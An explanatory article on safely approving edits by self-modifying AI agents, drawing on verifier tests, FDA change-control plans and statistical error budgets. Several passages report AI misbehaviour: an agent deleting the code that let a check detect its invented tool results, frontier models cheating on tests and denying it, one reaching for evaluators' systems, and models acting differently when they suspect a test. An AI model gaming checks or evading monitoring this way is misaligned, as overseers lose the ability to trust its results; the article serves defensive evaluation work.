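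The reference also has a gap, because it checks only the final state of the database. If the agent cancels the right booking without asking, the conversation still passes. A judge could therefore agree perfectly with the database check and still be useless for testing the confirmation rule. For that rule, the airline would need people to label a set of conversations by whether the customer clearly agreed. Wang and Qi allow for this, since their reference doesn't have to be a program. It only has to stay fixed, so that the airline can score the same labelled set again whenever the verifier changes.

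### A judge that always gave the same score

Uniphore's platform already had a verifier that had partly stopped working without anyone noticing. The verifier was a judge model that scored training examples, not prompt edits. Before the platform retrained a small model, the judge rated the variety of the examples from 0 to 1, and a set that scored too low was not supposed to be used. The judge was meant to give a lower score if most of the examples came from a single task.

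Wang and Qi gave the judge sets of examples that differed only in how evenly they were spread across tasks. With examples from three tasks, it returned 0.250 in all 40 runs, whether the most common task supplied a third of the examples or 83% of them. It reported no error, and the developers had assumed it worked because it always returned a number.

The same thing happened in 9 of the 37 configurations tested. All nine used Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three judge models and the one in production. But Haiku was used in 33 of the 37, so that count proves little. A direct comparison is more convincing because, on identical inputs, the scores from Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 both changed as the imbalance grew.

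The failure was also hard to predict. With examples from six tasks instead of three, Haiku's average score correctly fell from 0.938 to 0.371 as the imbalance grew. For a different agent, the judge worked perfectly with three tasks but gave constant scores with four, five and eight. A successful test in one configuration therefore shows little about whether the judge will work in another. The FAA's order similarly allowed a manufacturer to qualify a tool only for a specific system.

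If a judge always gives the same score, the effect on edits depends on how the gate uses that score. Tayebati and colleagues' gate requires an improvement of at least 0.05, so it would reject every rule, while a gate that only requires the agent to do no worse than before would accept them all. A judge's scores might also change on the original failure but stay constant on protected cases, which would make harmful edits look harmless.

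Wang and Qi recommend a test that they call "delete the signal", which takes only a few steps:

1. Take a real input to the verifier.
2. Remove all trace of the property that the verifier is supposed to judge, instead of setting it to a neutral value.
3. Run the original and the altered version the same number of times.
4. Compare the scores. If they are the same, the verifier is ignoring the property.

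Suppose the airline has a judge that scores whether customers agreed to a cancellation. To test it, an engineer could take conversations in which the customer agreed and delete the agent's question and the customer's yes. If the scores stay the same, the judge isn't checking for consent. The test took Wang and Qi 40 calls to the model. They advise repeating it whenever the judge's model, prompt or request format changes, and they no longer rely on measurements of the judge's strength made before the change. Passing the test shows only that the judge responds to consent, so the airline still needs to measure the judge's strength.

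Replacing a vague instruction with a numerical rule solved the problem on Uniphore's platform. When the prompt capped the score at 0.10 if one task supplied more than half of the examples, the judge kept to the cap in all 30 runs. With the original wording, it scored 0.10 or lower in none of 30 runs on the same inputs. Likewise, "Fail the conversation if the agent cancels before the customer's explicit yes" is a better instruction for the airline's judge than "consider whether the agent was careful".

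Model judges can also respond to the wrong thing. During development, Tayebati and colleagues found that their judges penalised agents for using the system's own tools for reading notices and rules. In a sample of the judges' explanations, 14% blamed these calls, and 31 scores were wrongly zero. After the researchers told the judges to treat the tools as neutral, only 0.17% of 4,800 explanations blamed the calls, and one score was wrongly zero. The researchers found the problem by reading the explanations and could not have found it from the scores alone.

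### Does a weaker verifier choose worse edits?

There is little experimental evidence that weaker verifiers choose worse edits, although it seems obvious that they would. Wang and Qi had verifiers of different strengths pick the best of eight versions of an airline agent's prompt. They created the weaker verifiers by randomly reversing some of the reference's verdicts. As strength fell from 1 to about 0, the chosen version's success rate on new tasks dropped further below that of the version a perfect verifier would have picked, with a gap of up to 6.7 percentage points.

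This trend was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.23), and there was no trend at all on the retail tasks. The experiment had little chance of detecting one, because the version a perfect verifier would pick was only 6.9 points better than the average version, so even a random choice would do almost as well. Wang and Qi estimate that they would have needed about 220 test tasks instead of 20.

Random reversals may also understate the harm. They tend to cancel out when a gate averages many conversations, but the real judge kept making the same mistake on the same task. An edit that mainly affects that kind of task would get the wrong score no matter how many times the gate replayed it.

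The strength at which weak verifiers began to cause losses ranged from 0.41 to 0.56, depending on how many runs the gate averaged, so the results don't provide a minimum that every developer could adopt. The airline would have to find its own threshold, starting from how much harm a wrongly accepted edit would do.

### Keeping the verifier out of the agent's reach

A strong verifier is of little use if the agent can change what the verifier measures. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which a self-modifying agent was supposed to fix a fault. In long sessions, its model sometimes wrote a tool call and its result, such as a list of passing tests, as ordinary text without running anything.

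To detect imitated tool calls, the agent's code added special markers to the record whenever the agent really used a tool. A separate check looked for the same markers in the model's own text, where they would appear only if the model was imitating a tool call. One version of the agent reached the maximum score of 2.0 after two modifications by removing the code that wrote the markers, despite instructions not to change the markers. The check then found no imitations, although the model was still inventing tool results.

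Another version scored 1.67 by actually reducing the problem. A gate that kept the highest-scoring version would have kept the one that defeated the check. A process that tries many edits and keeps the best-scoring ones will tend to find such loopholes, even without any intention to deceive.

Zhang and colleagues hid the checking code from the agent while it modified itself. They found that agents defeated the check more often when the code was visible, but even when hidden, the check depended on markers that the agent could delete. They suggest giving self-modifying systems a part that the agent can't modify and that can evaluate and halt the rest.

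The booking agent's verifier therefore needs its inputs protected as well as its code. The agent must not be able to edit the test tasks, the pass mark, the judge's prompt or the records the judge reads. If the judge works from a summary the agent wrote, the agent can improve its score by writing better summaries. The airline's own systems should record each conversation and every change to the booking database. Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, makes the same argument about monitoring and recommends treating the systems that record and display an agent's actions as security-critical infrastructure.

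The agent in that experiment ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, but newer models also exploit tests. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five frontier models AISI tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated. Most did not admit it when asked, so a gate can't rely on the agent's own account of how it passed. AISI describes its results as lower bounds because its monitor may have missed some attempts. In one case, a misconfigured task was impossible to solve, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage. Keeping the verifier's files out of the agent's folder is therefore not enough if the agent can reach the verifier over a network.

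### Agents that suspect a test

Even a strong, well-protected verifier measures only how the agent behaves during the test. In one AISI test before the release of Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated, according to the Chinese news report *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026). *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind this finding, concludes that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor agents are weakening.

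A model can consider the possibility that it is being tested and still act as it would with real customers. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a measure closer to behaviour. A judge model with access to readings of the audited model's internal activity linked awareness of the test to a concrete choice in 43% of Anthropic's automated audits of Mythos 5.2 and 36% of those of Opus 5.5. But cheema points out that Anthropic published little about whether this made the models' behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

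Two other experiments measured the effect on behaviour:

| Experiment | What changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 on a task that tempts it to take a shortcut | One added line describing the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour | Shortcuts fell from 34% to 7% of runs |
| OpenAI's safety tests of agents | A statement that the agent is under evaluation | No significant change |
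| The same safety tests | A correct or incorrect statement of what the test measures | Large changes in opposite directions |

The first result comes from *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), whose author describes the work as very tentative. It covers one very obvious test, and the same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, moving its rate from 57% to 53%. The other two results come from *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026). All six models in that study did worse in safety tests than in comparable real work, whereas agents that behave well only when watched would be expected to do better in tests. The gap was largest in the models that most often guessed the test's purpose wrongly.

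Tests can therefore make an agent look better or worse than it is, but bad behaviour in a test still counts as evidence. In July 2026, during an AISI cybersecurity test, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often reasoned, without valid grounds, that its targets were simulated. In replications, it frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The paper advises evaluators not to dismiss bad behaviour just because the model believed the setting was simulated. Good behaviour is harder to interpret, since it may depend on the agent recognising the test.

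A replay gate is partly protected because it tests the old and new versions in the same setting. If both are equally cautious during tests, the comparison may still be fair. But the edit itself can change how cautious the new version is during tests. Suppose the copy of the booking database contains only invented customers with improbable names. An agent that stores memories from replayed conversations could note that these customers always expect to be asked before a cancellation. It could then ask them every time but still cancel real customers' bookings without asking. The airline can prevent this particular problem by discarding everything the agent stores during replay.

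It can also build its tests from recent bookings, replacing the personal details with realistic ones. It can then compare the agent's behaviour in replay with its behaviour in a random sample of live conversations, using the same verifier to score both. If the agent asks for confirmation before 98% of cancellations in replay but only 80% of comparable ones with real customers, a pass in replay is poor evidence that the confirmation rule works.

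## Approving a range of future edits in advance

The airline still has to decide which edits can go live once they pass the gate, without anyone at the airline approving each one. Aviation and medical regulators have faced the same decision about products that learn from data. The FAA's approach is to keep such a product fixed while it is in service. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the US, lets the maker describe future changes in its original application and make them later without applying again.

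### Keeping the product fixed

The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* distinguishes "learned" AI from "learning" AI. Developers train a learned system beforehand, and it stays the same on the aircraft. A learning system continues to change while in use.

Learned AI fits the usual change cycle. Developers may record flight data and use it to train a better version, but each new version needs its own safety evidence, which limits how often they can release one. Even for learned AI, the FAA considers its current software guidance inadequate, because nobody can trace a neural network's weights back to requirements.

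The FAA's main objection to learning AI is that nobody can assess every version. The system might also get worse in service, for example by learning something false or true only in unusual conditions. The FAA therefore treats such systems as a research topic. It suggests that the safety evidence would have to cover the learning process, or that developers would have to build safeguards into the environment where the system operates. New regulations might require continuous performance monitoring or repeated certification. The FAA wants to gain experience with AI first where a failure would do little harm, such as in small drones and experimental aircraft.

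The booking agent's weights are fixed, but its prompt and memory change between conversations, so it is a learning system under the FAA's definition. The airline could make it a learned system by holding its edits for a weekly release. The agent would propose rules during the week, and then, as in an ordinary change cycle, engineers would test them together as one new version and a manager would release it on Monday. The drawback is that a mistake the agent could have corrected on Tuesday would continue for six more days.

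The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is still writing its rules for AI. In November 2025 it published NPA 2025-07, which proposes detailed specifications for applying the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems to aviation. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), the proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning in systems that assist people (Level 1) or work with them (Level 2). Public comments closed in March 2026, and AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will adapt the framework to each part of aviation.

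In June 2026 EASA (2026) also released a draft concept paper that adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and Level 3 systems, which may operate with no person present. Developers can complete reinforcement learning before a system enters service, so adding it doesn't mean EASA would accept learning in flight. In a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities that September, EASA (2026) listed configuration control and monitoring after release among the evidence it expects, but did not mention systems that keep learning in service. The levels don't address learning in service either, because they describe how closely a person supervises the system. An agent that only gives advice would be at Level 1 even if it rewrote its own instructions every hour.

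### What a change control plan contains

A maker of medical devices normally needs a new FDA authorisation for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, US law has allowed an exception for changes that follow a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), which the FDA reviews and authorises together with the device. The FDA issued final guidance on plans for AI devices in December 2024. That guidance explains a plan's three parts in detail, mostly as recommendations rather than legal requirements. The current edition, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), calls for the same three parts.

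The description of modifications lists each planned change and the reason for it. The FDA recommends that makers include only a limited number of specific, verifiable changes and link each one to a particular test. A maker might plan to retrain a model on more data of the same kind, let the device accept images from other cameras, or improve results for one group of patients within the approved population. The changes must keep the device within its intended use.

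The modification protocol describes how the maker will make these changes, from collecting data and retraining the model to evaluating it and releasing the update. The maker sets acceptance criteria beforehand, keeps the test data away from the people developing the model, and compares each new version with both the original device and the latest one. The FDA also suggests questions for the maker to answer, and some would suit the airline's verifier. One is whether errors in the reference answers tend to occur in the same cases as the device's errors. Another is how the maker will prevent developers from learning too much about reused test data.

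In the impact assessment, the maker takes each listed change and compares the original device with a version that has only that change. The maker then explains how the planned tests will control the risks, how the changes affect one another, and what their combined effect is.

The plan also states whether software will make a change automatically or a person will take part. The FDA is willing to consider automatic changes, which it also calls "continuous learning", but regards them as more complex and advises makers to set clear limits on their range. The FDA's position is more permissive than the FAA's roadmap, though a maker must still persuade the FDA case by case.

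A change may apply to every device on the market or only to the devices at one hospital. The plan must describe the conditions that justify a local change. The booking agent makes both kinds of change, since a new rule in its prompt affects every customer and a stored seat preference affects only one.

### Changes that fall outside the plan or fail the test

If the plan doesn't list a change, the maker follows the ordinary rules, which require a new application if the change is significant. A listed change can also fall outside the plan if the maker departs from the protocol. In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, a company retrains software that recommends ventilator settings, as its plan allows, but has to judge the results against a reference standard other than the one in the protocol, so it needs a new authorisation. If the airline replaced the model that judges its edits, edits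 tested with the new model would fall outside its plan for the same reason.

A device that deviates from its authorised plan generally counts as "adulterated and misbranded" under US law, and the FDA may have it seized or ask a court to stop its sale. Changing the plan generally requires a new authorisation.

When a change fails its acceptance criteria, the maker must record the failure and leave the change out. It may repeat the test only if an investigation shows that the cause was unrelated to the plan. Otherwise, a maker could keep testing until a bad change passed by chance. A bad change with a 10% chance of passing each test has a 41% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. Self-editing agents make this problem worse because they can reword a rejected rule and resubmit it within seconds.

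### An alarm for unstable patients

Another of the FDA's examples is intensive care software that analyses signals such as heart rhythm and blood pressure and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The maker wants to retrain it to reduce false alarms. Under the plan, the retrained version must sound false alarms significantly less often, and its sensitivity, the share of real emergencies it detects, must not fall below the original device's by more than a set amount, called the non-inferiority margin.

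The FDA leaves the numbers blank. Suppose the original device detects 92% of emergencies and the margin is 3 percentage points, so the maker has to show sensitivity above 89%. In testing, the retrained model detects 91.5%. If the test includes 1,000 emergencies, the lower bound of the 95% confidence interval is 89.8% and the change passes. With only 200 emergencies, the lower bound is 87.6% and the same model fails.

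Under this rule, a maker with too little evidence can't release the change. But most of the replay gates described earlier keep an edit unless a replay shows harm, so a smaller test lets more harmful edits through.

In a variation on the example, the retrained software turns out to predict instability before it begins. Even though this improvement could help patients, the maker needs a new authorisation to advertise it, because the plan neither lists it nor includes a method for testing predictions.

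*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes a real update under such a plan to Fibresolve, a device that helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs. The new version had to meet the same targets for sensitivity and specificity (the share of healthy cases correctly identified) as the original. The developers made sure no patient's data appeared in both the training and test sets, and checked that the new version was no worse than the previous one for subgroups of patients.

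### How many devices have plans

Few device makers use this option. Patryk Dabek and colleagues found that only 43 of the 794 AI devices the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025 (5.4%) had authorised plans, as Eglovitch (2026) reports in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports a higher share in a different sample, 28 of 168 devices from 2024 (16.7%).

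Dabek and colleagues couldn't identify what holds makers back. Perhaps many can't predict their changes precisely enough to list them. Even among the 43 plans, only 72% reported all four elements the researchers looked for: the list of modifications, the protocol, the impact assessment and a plan for notifying users.

### Changes determined in advance under the AI Act

*Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024) explains that in the US, sector agencies such as the FDA make these rules, while in the EU, the AI Act governs high-risk systems that continue to learn. Article 43(4) of the Act exempts a change to such a system from a new conformity assessment if the provider determined the change to the system and to its performance at the time of the initial assessment and described it in the technical documentation.

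This condition is harder to meet because it covers performance as well as the change itself. A provider that writes only "the agent will improve its own prompt" has determined neither the change nor its effect. A provider comes closer by writing "the agent may add questions to the interview, and the share of qualified candidates it rejects will stay below 5%", but this still doesn't identify the questions.

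The check on such a description can also be weaker than in the US, where the FDA reviews every plan before a device maker can use it. For most of the high-risk uses that the Act lists, including recruitment, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself. The provider of a recruitment agent could therefore decide that its own description was specific enough.

### Regulators on generative AI and agents

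No regulator has yet tried a change control plan on a medical device that resembles the booking agent. The FDA's list of AI devices had grown to 1,614 by September 2026, but none used generative AI, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026). *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) takes this absence as a sign that the FDA may lack the tools to evaluate devices that do.

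On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. Lenz's *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026) points out that some of its 26 questions are about agents. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), it also proposes judging a device's risk partly by how independently the device acts, on a scale from supplying information to fully autonomous action. None of this is policy, and the FDA left open whether existing law would allow the approaches it discusses. The FDA received more than 500 comments, and RAPS's *GenAI* says their advice varied widely.

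In the discussion paper, the FDA suggests that makers could repeat benchmark tests on modified devices, and asks how to evaluate an AI agent that supervises a device. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) points out that the FDA does not explain what evidence a maker needs when a judge model has selected the change. The article proposes that the maker should then document an independent clinical evaluation under the plan's protocol. The airline's equivalent would be labels from people who did not help build the judge.

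### A plan for the booking agent

The airline doesn't need a regulator's permission to write its own plan like this. The example below is invented but follows the structure of the FDA's guidance. "Not covered" means a person must approve the edit separately.

| Part of the plan | Terms |
|---|---|
| Scope | The agent books, changes and cancels flights for the current customer. The starting point is the approved baseline with prompt revision 14. A named manager is responsible for the plan. |
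| Memory edits allowed immediately | Seat, meal and language preferences for one customer, chosen from fixed lists |
| Edits allowed if the gate accepts them | A prompt rule of up to 40 words that makes the agent ask, check or explain something; a note of up to 40 words about one customer's stated needs; rewording or deleting a rule added under this plan |
| Not covered | Changes to tools, skills, permissions, the summariser, the test tasks, the verifier or this plan; new subjects such as visas; rules that weaken a confirmation or identity check in the baseline; notes about customers in general |
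| Test for each gated edit | Replay the original failure, 16 protected cases on the same subject and 10 cases in which the agent should refuse |
| Limits for each gated edit | The failure improves; the agent never acts without the required consent; it still refuses all 10 requests; no protected case gets worse in two replays in a row |
| Failed edits | Record and discard the edit. The agent may submit one revised version, and after that a person decides. |
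| Full review | After 20 gated edits, 30 days, or a change of model or outside service, run each of the 50 tasks eight times on both the current agent and the baseline. A person then approves a new baseline or rolls the agent back. |
| Limit for the full review | The 95% confidence interval rules out a fall of more than 5 percentage points in the success rate |
| Rollback | Restore the baseline prompt and free-text notes if unconfirmed changes to bookings become significantly more frequent than under the baseline, if the prompt's hash is wrong, or if the verifier fails its weekly "delete the signal" test. Keep the fixed-list preferences. |

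The number of runs needed depends on the margin. If 8% of outcomes differ by chance, as Wang and Qi found in one of their comparisons, the difference in success rate over 200 conversations has a standard error of about 2 percentage points. An edit with no effect would then fail the 5-point limit about 30% of the time. With 400 conversations for each version, it would fail about 6% of the time. The airline could save money with a smaller test, but would have to accept either more false rejections or a wider margin.

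The rollback condition refers to the baseline's rate because the baseline also sometimes cancels without asking. One bad cancellation therefore doesn't show that the edits made the agent worse, and a rollback would remove any good confirmation rule the agent has since added.

The agent could store "aisle" immediately under this plan. "Confirm before any cancellation" would go to the gate, which would probably reject it because it makes the agent ask again after a clear yes. The agent could then submit the narrower version. The plan doesn't cover the note that regular customers dislike long recaps, because that note generalises about customers. It also leaves out the tool for looking up fares in batches. That tool can't change a booking, but the FDA's advice to keep the list short and specific is sensible here too. A rule about visas would need separate approval even if every answer it produced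 was right, just as the alarm that learned to predict would.

### Whether a plan can cover open-ended text

Most rows of this plan contain specific terms that a program could check, but the row that allows prompt rules doesn't. It allows "a rule of up to 40 words that makes the agent ask, check or explain something", which covers too many possible sentences for anyone to assess before approving the plan. The FDA asks for specific changes, which this row doesn't describe.

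A defender of the plan could reply that it doesn't need to specify the content of a change if it specifies the limits and the procedure. The FDA already accepts something similar. When the maker of the patient alarm retrains its model, nobody can predict the new weights. The FDA approves the purpose of the retraining, the source of the data, the test and the margin. The FAA's suggestion that evidence for learning systems should address the learning itself also supports this reply.

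The comparison works for the alarm because the software can only sound the alarm or stay silent, whatever its weights are. The rates of missed emergencies and false alarms therefore measure most of the harm it can do. The booking agent can do anything its tools allow. Suppose it writes the rule "If a customer misses the outbound flight, ask whether to cancel the return". The rule adds a question, stays within the plan's scope and weakens no confirmation. But it could lead tired customers to give up seats they still need, and the success rate won't change if none of the test conversations involves a missed flight.

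The limits are also harder to apply to text. In the FDA's example of software that analyses photographs of skin, the plan allows the maker to add new smartphones if their cameras meet a minimum specification. An engineer can settle that by checking the phone's data sheet. The airline's plan excludes rules that weaken a confirmation, but the agent might propose "Treat a customer who gives a reason for cancelling as having confirmed". This is under 40 words and looks like a clarification, yet it would let the agent cancel a booking when a customer was only thinking aloud. A program can count the words, but only a person or a model can recognise that the rule weakens the confirmation. If a model does it, the limit is only as reliable as that model's judgement, and Wang and Qi's judge passed about one bad conversation in ten.

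The impact assessment is also difficult because it must describe how the planned changes affect one another. Twenty new rules form 190 pairs, any of which could conflict, and none of the rules has been written when the manager signs the plan. The full review tests them together, but only after some have been in use for weeks. Reusing the same 50 tasks also makes each new pass less convincing, which is one reason to adopt a statistical policy for the whole sequence of edits.

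The airline can make the plan more specific by having the agent fill in a template instead of writing free text. A template such as "Before [action], confirm [detail]", with six actions and four details to choose from, allows 24 possible rules. Engineers could test each rule in 200 conversations, or 4,800 in total, before approving the plan. The agent could then, without further review, add any rule that passed. Engineers could also test the pairs of rules most likely to conflict.

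Templates limit which rules the agent can write. This template has no place for "unless the customer has already given a clear yes", the exception that made the cancellation rule safe to use. Engineers can add an exception once they know they need it, but the agent discovered this one only by failing. The airline could therefore approve template rules in advance and keep free-text rules in its test environment until a person has read them. The gate would already have removed the rules that failed replay, but at the rate Tayebati and colleagues recorded, that person would still have about 78 to read per run.

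## Limiting the total effect of many small edits

The booking agent can perform worse at the end of the run than at the start, even if a person reads all 78 rules and each one passes its test. The gate tests each edit separately, allows each one a small loss, and has a small chance of passing an edit it should reject. Over dozens of edits, the small losses add up, and so does the chance that at least one bad edit gets through.

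### How small allowances add up

Suppose the gate scores the share of requests the agent completes and the share of changes it confirms properly, each from 0 to 1. It accepts an edit unless either score falls by more than 0.05. The first edit adds a question before each change. Some customers give up, so completion falls by 0.025, but confirmation rises by 0.0125. The second edit shortens the questions, so completion rises by 0.0125, but confirmation falls by 0.025. The agent keeps alternating between such edits.

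| After edit | Completion, compared with the start | Confirmation, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.025 | +0.0125 |
| 2 | −0.0125 | −0.0125 |
| 3 | −0.0375 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.025 | −0.025 |
| 20 | −0.125 | −0.125 |

All 20 edits pass, but both scores end up 0.125 lower. Each edit stayed within the margin, so none of the 20 decisions was a mistake. More accurate tests would not help, and might speed up the decline by passing such edits more reliably. Medical statisticians call this bio-creep, and it can happen in drug trials if each new drug only has to be not much worse than the one approved before it.

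The other problem is errors in testing. Suppose the agent proposes 100 harmful edits, and each has an independent 5% chance of passing the tests. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%, and on average five do. An agent that makes about 144 proposals per run would reach 100 within a single run, though not all of them would be harmful.

To stop the drift, the gate has to compare new versions with the right earlier version. It also has to make each test stricter when there are many tests, to limit how many edits it wrongly accepts.

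### Which earlier version to compare with

The biostatisticians Feng, Emerson and Simon studied both problems in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019), after the FDA first proposed what later became the change control plan. They simulated software that classifies patients as ill or healthy. Its maker keeps proposing new versions, and an automatic policy approves or rejects each one. A new version is acceptable if neither sensitivity nor specificity falls by more than 0.05 and at least one of them rises.

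One simulation ran for 200 rounds, and each proposal was 0.025 worse on one measure and 0.0125 better on the other, as in the airline example. In another, the proposals improved for 15 rounds and then alternated between ten rounds of getting worse and ten of getting better. The table shows average sensitivity at the end, and specificity was almost the same.

| What the policy compared each new version with | Steady decline | Ups and downs |
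|---|---|---|
| Nothing (it kept the first version) | 0.788 | 0.697 |
| The last approved version | 0.715 | 0.801 |
| The first version | 0.779 | 0.749 |
| All approved versions | 0.778 | 0.799 |

Comparing each new version with the last approved one failed in the steady decline because each approval lowered the standard. That policy approved about ten versions per run, while the two policies below it in the table approved about two.

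Comparing each version with the first stopped the decline almost immediately. After two of the alternating changes, both measures are 0.0125 below the original, so the policy rejects the version because neither has risen. The airline's gate checks only the margin, so it would not stop the sequence until the seventh edit, when completion would be 0.0625 below the original. But comparing with the first version worked badly when some proposals improved the software and others made it worse, because software that had become much better than its first version could lose most of that gain and still pass. The policy approved both good and bad versions, 43 in 100 rounds.

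Comparing each new version with all approved versions worked in both simulations. A version that meets this standard is never more than 0.05 below the best earlier version on either measure. The policy runs the comparisons from the oldest version to the newest and stops at the first failure. To be approved, a bad version therefore has to pass the first comparison it should fail, and the chance of that is no higher than the error rate of that one test, however many comparisons there are.

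The FDA recommends comparing a modified device with both the original device and the latest version. This keeps the device from falling far below the original, but one that has gained ten points could still lose them in small steps.

The airline's own plan has a similar weakness. Every full review compares the agent with the current baseline, allows a fall of up to 5 points, and can set a new baseline. With 400 conversations per version, a true fall of one point would pass about 80% of the time. After ten such reviews, the agent could be ten points worse than the version the airline first approved. The airline should therefore keep every earlier baseline and, in each review, also compare the agent with at least the original and the best one.

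The strict policy is slower to approve good changes. When every proposal was 4 points better than the current version, average sensitivity over 20 rounds was 0.753 under the strict policy and 0.771 under the policy that compared proposals only with the last approved version.

### An error budget for the whole run

Feng and colleagues combined the strict comparison with an error budget, a fixed total allowance for wrong approvals. In their simulations, the policy was limited to an expected 0.2 wrong approvals in any 15 rounds. Each test used part of this allowance, which became available again once the test was more than 15 rounds old. Otherwise, later tests would have so little allowance left that almost nothing could pass. A variant of the policy also added to the allowance whenever a new version proved better than the previous best.

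Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, propose a budget that never refills. The name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes itself only after proving that the change is useful. Wu and colleagues replace the proof with a statistical test. The developer chooses δ, the highest acceptable probability that the system will ever accept an edit that brings no improvement. Test number *k* may then have an error rate of at most

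δ ÷ [*k*(*k* + 1)]

With δ = 5%, the allowances shrink quickly:

| Test | Calculation | Permitted error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 ÷ (1 × 2) | 2.5% |
| 10 | 0.05 ÷ (10 × 11) | 0.045% |
| 100 | 0.05 ÷ (100 × 101) | 0.0005% |

The allowances never add up to more than 5%, however many edits the agent proposes. Each 1 ÷ [*k*(*k* + 1)] equals 1/*k* − 1/(*k* + 1), so nearly everything in the sum cancels. The tests don't have to be independent, because the chance of at least one error can't exceed the sum of the separate chances. But the gate must count every test it starts, including the failed ones, and restarting the agent must not reset the count.

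If the airline knows roughly how many proposals to expect, it can divide the budget equally. With 144 proposals, each test gets 0.035%, which is more than Wu and colleagues' formula gives from the 12th test on.

The main drawback is that the gate starts to reject good edits. Wu and colleagues considered an edit that wins 55% of its comparisons with the current version and loses 45%, when the gate can make at most 512 comparisons. They calculated that their test would accept this edit 24% of the time if it came first, 5% if it came tenth and 1% if it came 40th. Even the best possible test would accept the same edit in tenth place only 15% of the time.

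They also ran 2,000 simulations of 40 rounds in each of four settings. With the budget, 0.15% to 0.20% of runs included at least one wrong acceptance, compared with 3.35% to 3.95% when the gate applied a 5% test to each edit. Nearly all of this difference came from edits that had no effect. Both gates stopped almost every harmful edit, because the 5% error rate is a worst case that applies to borderline edits, and clearly harmful ones pass far less often. The 99.4% calculated above is therefore also a worst case. In the two settings where improvements were smallest, the budget cut the number of good edits accepted from about 1.3 per run to 0.3. This is a poor trade for an agent whose bad edits are mostly useless rather than harmful.

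In a different test, where the system chose settings for a numerical calculation, the budget did not change the number of wrong acceptances. A simple gate that accepted any edit with a better score on eight trial tasks made a wrong acceptance in 76.5% of runs. Two gates that required proper evidence for each edit, one with a budget and one without, made none in 2,000 runs, though the one with the budget needed about nine times as many evaluations as the simple gate. In both experiments, requiring this evidence prevented most of the wrong acceptances.

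A limit on the total error rate lets a developer add up the gains from individual edits. In *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) consider a gate that calculates a minimum gain for each edit it accepts. They prove that if the error rates of all the steps add up to at most 5%, then with at least 95% probability the agent's total improvement is at least the sum of those minimum gains. This holds even though each edit depends on the earlier ones.

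Their gate requires the gain on failed tasks to outweigh any possible loss on tasks the agent already handled well. That creates a ceiling. Suppose the agent fails 10% of its tasks, the gate allows an average change of 0.05 on the other 90%, and measurement errors total 0.03. The highest score at which the gate can still confirm an improvement is just under

1 − (0.90 × 0.05) − 0.03 = 0.925

An agent above this score may still improve, but this gate can't confirm it. Cai and colleagues avoid this limit by measuring each edit's actual losses instead of assuming the largest permitted loss. Even then, gains shrink as the agent approaches a perfect score, and smaller gains take more testing to confirm.

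### Testing an edit as a bet

With an ordinary statistical test, the error rates above are valid only if the developer fixes the number of trials in advance. If the gate instead checks the results after each of ten equal batches and stops as soon as they look significant, a nominal 5% error rate rises to about 19%. But fixing the number wastes trials on edits that are obviously good or bad.

Anytime-valid tests solve this problem by treating the test as a series of bets. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) gives a simple version for self-editing agents. The gate starts with an imaginary capital of 1. The current and edited agents attempt the same tasks, and on each task the gate bets half its capital that the edited agent will do better. The capital grows by half if only the edited agent succeeds, halves if only the current agent succeeds, and otherwise stays the same. The gate accepts the edit as soon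 as the capital reaches 20, and rejects it if the tasks run out first.

The capital is an e-value, a measure of the evidence against the assumption that the edit is not good enough. If that assumption is true, wins are no more likely than losses, so the capital doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. Otherwise a gambler could make money from a fair game by playing until the capital reached 20 and then leaving. Because the limit covers the whole series of bets, the gate can check the capital after every task and stop at any point.

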